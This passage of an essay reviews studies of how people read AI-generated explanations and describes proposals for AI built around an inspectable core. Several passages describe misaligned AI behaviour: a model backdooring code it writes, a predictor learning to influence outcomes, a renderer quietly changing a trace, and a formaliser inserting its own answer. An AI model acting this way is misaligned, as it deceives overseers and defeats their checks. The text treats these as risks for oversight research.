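Explicit rules are also easy to change. If a bank decides that its 25% cut-off is too strict, an employee can edit one number and rerun old applications to see which decisions would change. But customers can challenge a rule only if they know about it. A clear letter about the length of a loan gives the applicant no reason to question the cut-off, which someone chose before the reasoner ran. A program could add a fixed sentence giving the cut-off, who set it and when.

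A readable explanation also lets people find the step they dispute. An applicant who learns that the bank counted a debt they have already repaid can object to that one fact. But readers may struggle to tell which steps matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

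This result is less of a problem for systems with a separate reasoner. The participants read a chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A rule engine records which steps depend on which, and the renderer should state this explicitly, because readers probably can't infer it from the order of the sentences.

### What readers prefer

In *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems*, Schiese, Perevalov and Both compared explanations generated from templates with explanations generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their system answers questions with a chain of components, each of which fetches data with a database query and stores its results. Three experts in the field rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

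| What the text explained | Templates | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: correctness | 3.67 | 4.50 to 4.72 |
| Queries: usefulness | 3.67 | 3.78 to 4.11 |
| Results: overall quality | 3.70 | 3.59 and 3.71 |

The language models did better on the queries, for which the templates were ready-made sentences without slots. They had no real advantage on the results, which are closer to a trace. In one example, the model's text adds a score and a resource that aren't in the data and leaves out a position. A template that copies its values from the data would avoid all three errors, yet the experts rated the two kinds of text about equally on average.

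Most research with ordinary readers has compared prose with charts and numbers rather than with templates. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues had GPT-4 turn SHAP values into short "SHAPstories". Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists did in 77.8%. Five data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) reports a pilot study in which 12 of 20 people preferred narratives and four preferred charts.

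A convincing story can still be wrong. One of the sample SHAPstories describes a refused loan applicant as living "in their own house", but the data printed above the story list the applicant's housing as rented. Martens and colleagues describe the story as natural and sufficiently detailed but do not mention the error.

A more recent experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), measured how well people felt they understood the system. The researchers showed 128 people seven charts about AI predictions, with and without explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers linked most of the increase in trust to the greater feeling of understanding. People with the least experience of such charts gained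 the most.

But the prompt also included instructions to explain how each chart helps users and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. One text, about a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Someone who read this could reasonably trust the prediction more without understanding the chart any better. The experiment also didn't test whether people's understanding was correct.

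### Understanding and predicting the system

Martens and colleagues tested understanding in a survey of 68 people who played bank employees. Each person answered four types of question twice, once with a SHAPstory about one applicant and once with a SHAP chart about another.

| Task | With story | With chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changing two inputs would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
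| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The stories helped people predict the model's behaviour, although more than a third still got that question wrong. The much larger gain on the first question is less impressive because the prompt required every story to end with a summary. The difference on the third question could be due to chance. The fourth question has no right answer, but the figures were identical, so there is no sign that the stories made people more likely to follow the model. People tended to think the stories saved them time, but they took about 10% longer when they had the stories.

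*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more direct benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness, and their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher when they had a language model's explanations. But people who simply follow explanations that are mostly right will also become more accurate, so researchers need to include wrong explanations to find out whether people can oversee a system.

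### Noticing mistakes

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and a model's explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
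| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

About 60% of readers did not notice a missing step, even though the researchers asked them directly about errors. Some may have thought the step too obvious to mention. People who missed an error of any kind rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, about the same as people whose explanation had no error (3.23). People who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99.

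This is a problem for renderers because they often leave out conditions. Suppose bank staff who perform like these readers check 1,000 letters, 50 of which leave out an important condition. They would catch about 20 of the 50 and miss the other 30. They would also flag about 147 of the 950 good letters, so most of their objections would be mistaken. Staff who compared each letter with its trace should do much better, but few customers could make that comparison.

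Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of texts that used phrases such as "without doubt", 47.0% of texts with neutral wording and 50.4% of texts that used words such as "might". Their stated trust hardly changed.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when readers can't easily check an answer. They gave 125 people problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They split the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different explanations. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

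| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

Palod and colleagues found that a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. Each group judged only around 100 wrong answers, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The difference in helpfulness ratings was larger, with readers rating the one-sided argument highest. That group also accepted the most wrong answers,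 so a company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might pick the wrong kind.

A good reasoner should be wrong much less often than the AI in this experiment, so more of the readers' trust would be justified. The main danger would then be a false explanation of a correct decision. None of these experiments tested for this by comparing explanations with a trace, and readers may not consider the possibility. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many people, especially those who knew little about language models, took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

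### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using "high-risk" AI systems. The right applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of the systems covered are used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit.

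Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. However, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a guide from a privacy think tank, notes that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far people can rely on Article 86 before then.

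The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator turned down a customer. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract cost only €10 a month and her credit score was good, but she had failed an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the company used and how.

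A model-written explanation should fail the court's test, however clear it is, if it describes a procedure that was not actually applied. A bank's letter should fail if it gives an applicant's savings as a reason for refusal when they counted in the applicant's favour. So should a letter like GPT-4o mini's, which gave students' health as a factor in a prediction that did not use it. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that such errors are unevenly spread, so a company could also meet the standard more often for some groups of customers than for others.

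This is an inference from the ruling, since Dun & Bradstreet's fault was explaining too little, not sending out a language model's mistakes. But the court placed the duty on the company that controls the data, and it would be odd if choosing unreliable software weakened that duty. The court does not accept a bare trace as an explanation, so the company needs both an accurate text for the customer and a trace to show that the text is accurate.

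Omissions are harder to judge because Article 86 requires only the main elements of a decision. A short letter can leave out a minor input, but not the condition that decided the case. Even a letter that matches its trace could fail the court's test if the trace is a list of attributions that misrepresents what the prediction model did.

### Keeping oversight real

Linking each sentence to the reasoning step it describes would make omissions easier to notice. In the trader example, a reader could click on "the market accepted the order" to see rule 1 and both its conditions, including the absence of a recorded closure. A program should attach the links, because a language model might cite the wrong step. The Vadalog pipeline already writes one plain sentence per step, so it could number those sentences and require the rewrite to keep the numbers.

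There is only indirect evidence that linking an explanation to the system's trace helps people. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But those sources supported claims about the world rather than showing why a system reached its result, as links to a trace do, and links help only if people follow them.

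Storing the trace with the text can help an auditor investigate a complaint, although none of these experiments tested this. If a bank changes its rules in June, rerunning an application from May may give a different result. The bank therefore needs to keep the facts, the version of the rules, the formal version of the question and the exact letter it sent. If the customer complains a year later, the auditor can then work out whether the decision was wrong or only the explanation was.

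Reviewers should also check specifically for missing conditions. Park and colleagues found that language models, like people, were worst at spotting missing steps, but that their success depended heavily on the question. When asked a general question about errors, a model found 31% of the omissions. When given a list of error types to look for, it found 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of the good texts in both cases. Asking only about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the good texts. When there is a trace, a program can list every condition for the reviewer to tick off, which should reduce these false alarms. Park and colleagues did not test whether more specific questions help human readers.

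The results on tone support removing phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt". Readers were most critical of hedged texts, but that does not justify adding "probably" to every sentence, because a needless hedge would misreport the trace.

A letter could also include the evidence on both sides. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were shown both. A loan letter would list the inputs that counted in the applicant's favour and give how close the predicted risk was to the cut-off. The program should take these from the trace, since a language model asked for counterarguments might invent them. The study's result is only suggestive, because the gain over showing no explanation was about 7 points, in groups of 25.

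Organisations can also test their own reviewers with planted errors, as Park and colleagues did with their participants. A bank could remove a condition from some letters, or reverse the stated effect of an input, and mix the altered letters in with those that staff check before sending. It would have to withdraw the altered letters afterwards. The bank would learn much more about its oversight from the share that staff catch than from a survey of whether they find the explanations helpful.

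## Could highly capable AI be built this way?

Most of the systems described so far do one job, such as explaining a refused loan or planning a degree. Some researchers want to build far more capable AI similarly, around a core that people can inspect. Neural networks would help to build this core, search for answers that the core can check, or handle language input and output. The table compares five proposals, starting with those that would keep networks furthest from the core.

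| Proposal | What reasons | What puts the result into words | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written by language models | An ordinary program | Templates or a language model | The program's code |
| Cognitive emulation | Components that follow human-like steps | The proposal leaves this open | Each step, and which parts nobody understands |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any AI can search, but a small program checks its proofs | Tools that display specifications and counterexamples | The safety specification and the model of the world |
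| Drexler's machine language | Networks working on a shared store of knowledge | A network that turns entries into sentences | The topic of an entry, and sometimes its content |
| Scientist AI | A network that estimates probabilities | An "Explainer" that proposes reasons as sentences | The reasons, their probabilities and the code that acts on them |

### Programs written by language models

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, points out that we can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because someone else can check it. To trust a chess move, though, we have to trust the player or be good at chess ourselves. The post suggests having a language model write a readable chess program, which then chooses the moves. People could check the program once instead of checking every move.

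The post's main example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't test it on every possible input. If the model instead wrote an expert system made of explicit rules, an engineer might be able to prove that no input makes the system recommend homeopathy. The language model would still be opaque, but the expert system would give the advice.

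Researchers have already built systems like this for games. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model translates a game's rules into Python code that lists the legal moves, works out what each move does and detects the end of the game. A standard search program then uses this code to choose moves. Aguilar Martín repeated the experiment with Connect Four in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), and the code and search program together beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

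The same paper shows how a generated program can pass its test and still be wrong. Researchers usually accept such a program once it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín left out a tie-break rule that decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The resulting program could pass the test, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited. But it scored only 40.4% against the complete version, which scored 49.5% against itself.

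The expected harm from a missing rule is

danger = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

where c is how much the missing rule lowers the score (0.091 here), r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of games in the test. With r = 2.5% and 100 games, the test misses the rule about 8% of the time, and the expected loss is only 0.007. If the rule came up in one random game in 1,000, the same test would miss it 90% of the time and the expected loss would be 0.082, almost the full cost.

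Showing the language models more examples didn't help. They translated the rules they had been given and never worked out the missing one. But better tests can help. In another game, Aguilar Martín replaced one of 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted planner, which exposed a fault that the random games had missed. A person who knows the rules could also read the code and notice that it has no tie-break, which would be much harder with a network.

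The code doesn't have to be Python. *LLM-COGNICA* (Koumi and Kakas, 2026) uses a language model to turn an organisation's policy into a restricted form of English. A program then makes the decision by weighing arguments for and against each option, templates supply the wording of the reasons, and a language model smooths it. In one example, the policy begins "All requests should be made via the helpdesk", which is translated as "IF the request is via the helpdesk THEN accept request". This turns an instruction about where to send requests into a reason for accepting them. An office manager who can't program could spot the change and correct it.

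### Keeping track of what nobody understands

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes building AI from components that imitate human reasoning. It uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding why. The system's designers would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it, much as programmers in the language Rust have to mark code that lacks the usual safety guarantees.

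Conjecture aims for a system that is good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". This is a stricter standard than readable code, which a traditional chess engine also has. The engine's search goes through millions of positions without producing reasons for a move. A system that met the standard would have ideas like king safety in its trace, so a language model putting the trace into words would not have to add them.

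Conjecture also wants to keep these systems within the human range of ability, so that existing laws and institutions can cope with them. It admits that this is a slower path to general AI, and one of its own examples counts against the approach. The chess program Deep Blue needed a lot of hand-crafting and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

The 2023 proposal left out most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Conjecture later offered *Tactics*, a programming product that lets users review every step of an automated process. Conjecture calls it the foundation of cognitive emulation. The product is useful for business software, but it is far less capable than a general system with human-level abilities.

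### Proofs that a small program can check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. In this approach, people write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a specification of acceptable behaviour. An AI must then produce a certificate showing that its plan or program meets the specification. The AI can be completely opaque because a small, trusted program checks the certificate.

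A simple example shows why checking can be much easier than searching. Suppose a heating controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute. If the error is e, let V = e². A minute later,

V = (e/2)² = e²/4

which is smaller than e² unless the error is already zero. This line of algebra covers every starting temperature, so nobody has to simulate them all. V is an example of a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity whose steady fall proves that a system settles down. For a network controlling a power grid, a suitable function would be far more complicated, but another network could search for it and a simple program could still check it.

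*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, is one attempt to put this into practice. It originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The plan has since changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general models were improving so quickly that specialised AI systems were no longer worth funding. The new director, Nora Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

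ARIA moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and made cybersecurity its first main application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of its correctness, which would protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control. The programme runs until the end of 2027. So far it has produced pilot work, including mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, and other teams are developing the tools.

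Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. Proving that a thermometer never reads above 25 degrees doesn't prove that the room never gets hotter than that. The formaliser has the same problem, but mistakes matter much more if the system runs a power grid than if it draws up a seating plan.

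### A language for machines

In *QNRs* (2021), short for "quasilinguistic neural representations", Eric Drexler proposes something between a knowledge graph and a neural network. It would replace words with lists of numbers, and grammar with a graph linking them. An entry for a protein, for example, could capture details that would be hard to put into a paragraph, with links to the other proteins it interacts with. Neural networks would read, compare and correct the entries in a huge shared store, and add new ones.

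The main attraction is that people could correct the store without retraining the networks that use it. If someone removed a false entry, every system that looked it up would stop relying on it. But people would first need to know what the entry meant. Drexler expects some entries to translate roughly into sentences. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars rather than molecules, but not what claim it contained.

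This makes it harder to check whether the sentences match the reasoning than in any of the systems described earlier. An auditor can compare a sentence about EGTech with the fact it came from, but would need another network's help to compare a sentence with a list of numbers. A commenter on *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* adds that the meanings of entries could drift over time. An accurate translation might then become wrong. Drexler also expects opaque networks to remain useful for acting and conversing, so even a readable store would explain only part of what a system did.

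The most similar working systems are language models that look things up in external collections of text. An early one from DeepMind performed about as well as GPT-3 with 1/25 of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. These models show that separating knowledge from the network can work. They don't show that people could read Drexler's language, because their collections hold ordinary text that people can already read.

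### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept a neural network as the reasoner. In their design, Scientist AI, a network called the Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI.

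Two rules are meant to keep the Predictor honest. First, its training data must distinguish "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", so the Predictor can learn what people claim without treating every claim as true. Second, training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, because such rewards could teach it to influence events instead of predicting them.

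The Explainer proposes statements that might account for an answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close this year, and the Explainer proposes that a cable has corroded. The Predictor puts the chance of corrosion at 30%, the chance of closure at 80% if the cable has corroded, and 10% if it hasn't. In simplified form, the answer is

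0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

An engineer who doubts the 30% can inspect the cable and redo the sum. The trace still wouldn't show why the network produced 30%, but it is more useful than an ordinary chain of thought because the stated probabilities help determine the answer. Ordinary code, which people can audit, then withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would be too dangerous.

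Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training has selected among Predictors, they can be grouped by how well they would score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. As an example with made-up figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R and C should both be small, but the proof doesn't establish this.

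The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification around it.

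Scientist AI is also the least finished of the five. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for labelling the training data but gives no algorithm for doing it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. A guardrail seems a sensible place to start because it can be useful without having all the capabilities of the system it monitors.

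### Who writes the rules, and who reads them?

The oldest objection to systems of explicit rules is that people have to write the rules. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years to build, and Bruno had to build thousands of task types for Moxia. The LessWrong post replied that many language models working together could do 1,000 years of programming over a weekend. This sounded fanciful in 2023 but is much more believable now. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

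But somebody still has to check the result. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading those 16,000 lines would take 80 hours. Writing programs faster therefore doesn't help much if people are supposed to read all of the code. A very large program may also be no easier to understand than a network.

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) retells a former employee's story about Oracle's database, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings. No one understands all of the code, even though people wrote it by hand in a language designed for people to read. After changing a single line, programmers have to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then fix the thousands that fail.

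Leahy and Alfour, who work at Conjecture, tell the story to argue that neural networks are even worse than Oracle's code. They have a point, because Oracle's programmers can at least test one part of the code by itself. If a company added a line to its recommendation program that ranked posts by an ethnic minority lower, investigators could find the line and the person who wrote it. In a neural network, the same bias might be spread over millions of numbers.

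Engineers can also check a large program without understanding it. To make sure the expert system never recommends homeopathy, they don't need to know how it diagnoses every disease, only that none of its rules can lead to that recommendation. A proof checker can confirm this however long the program is. This works well when people can state in advance exactly what must never happen, but less well for a requirement like "give good medical advice", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

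Checking a few properties can also miss faults elsewhere in the program. The LessWrong post acknowledges that the language model writing the program could insert a backdoor that people fail to notice. The post argues that making a model write honest code should still be easier than making a powerful agent safe in general, because writing software is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. This is plausible, but less reassuring if one model maintains the program for years.

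Some knowledge may not fit into a readable program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. One critic of the LessWrong post argues that intelligence itself may be too messy to write as one, since every example we have comes from a brain or a large network.

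The post replies that if no readable program can do a job, researchers also can't fully explain a network that does it, because a full explanation would amount to such a program. That seems right, but people rarely need a full explanation. They might be able to detect that a network is lying without rewriting it as code. Some research on understanding networks would therefore still be worthwhile even if readable programs failed, so the argument supports readable programs less than it first appears to.

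### Is the separate reasoner good enough?

It is hard to argue today that a separate reasoner gives better answers. A commenter on the same post asked for a hard and interesting task on which an expert system would beat a small network trained on GPT-4's answers, and the post's author had no example. The gap on open-ended problems has grown since then, and general language models now do better than most symbolic systems. Even on Wang and colleagues' contract questions, where a solver seems a natural choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right more often by itself than with the solver.

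Games are an exception. The Connect Four program beat the language model easily because the rules are settled and a computer can search far ahead. Tax calculations, timetables and access permissions are similar because someone has already written down what counts as a right answer. In such domains, a separate reasoner may be both better and easier to check.

In mathematics, people don't have to choose between a capable system and a checkable result, because finding a proof is separate from checking it. Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and independent checking programs accepted it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes essentially the same approach for engineering. The approach doesn't help with questions that have no proof to check, such as whether a company should enter a new market. It also leaves people with a certificate but no readable explanation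 of why the result is true.

A very capable language model is also a less predictable renderer. In Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' tests, models changed some effects that looked wrong to match common sense. A stronger model will know more about the subject than the reasoner, and may notice real mistakes in the trace. If it corrects them without saying so, readers will get a better answer but a false account of where it came from.

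Designers can reduce this risk by having a program print the verdict and showing any objection from the language model separately. They can also withhold the original question from the renderer, although a capable model could often guess it from the trace. The formaliser also needs monitoring, because a model that can solve the problem can write its own answer into the formal input.

### How much performance is a checkable core worth?

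Much of this dispute is empirical. Researchers could measure how much accuracy a readable program loses on a given job, and whether reviewers still find planted faults as the program grows from 1,000 lines to a million. They could train a small Scientist AI and compare its stated probabilities with what happens. For Drexler's store, they could test whether two independent translators give the same meaning for an entry, and whether they still do a year later.

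These measurements would show how much performance a system loses by having a checkable core, which varies a great deal. In Connect Four it loses nothing, because the system with the separate reasoner also plays better. On the contract questions, a company that used the solver's verdict instead of Claude's own answer would get about 85 more wrong answers per 1,000. It would gain little from the solver's proofs, because most of the errors came from translating the contracts, and a proof doesn't cover that step.

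A higher error rate can be worth accepting if people catch more of the errors. Suppose a network gives 20 wrong answers per 1,000 and a rule-based system gives 50, but staff can use the rule-based system's traces to find and correct 35 of the 50. Only 15 wrong answers would then reach customers, compared with 20 from the network if staff caught none of its mistakes. If staff corrected only 20 of the 50, 30 would reach customers, and the network would be the better choice. The experiments with readers suggest that designers shouldn't assume people will use the traces well.

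Measurement can't settle how much performance people should give up. A hospital might accept a few more errors if it could find the cause of each one and prevent it from recurring, while a film recommendation service probably wouldn't. For the most powerful systems, the choice also depends on competitors. Conjecture admits that its path is slower, so a company that took it alone could fall behind. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage, but ARIA's programme no longer relies on one.
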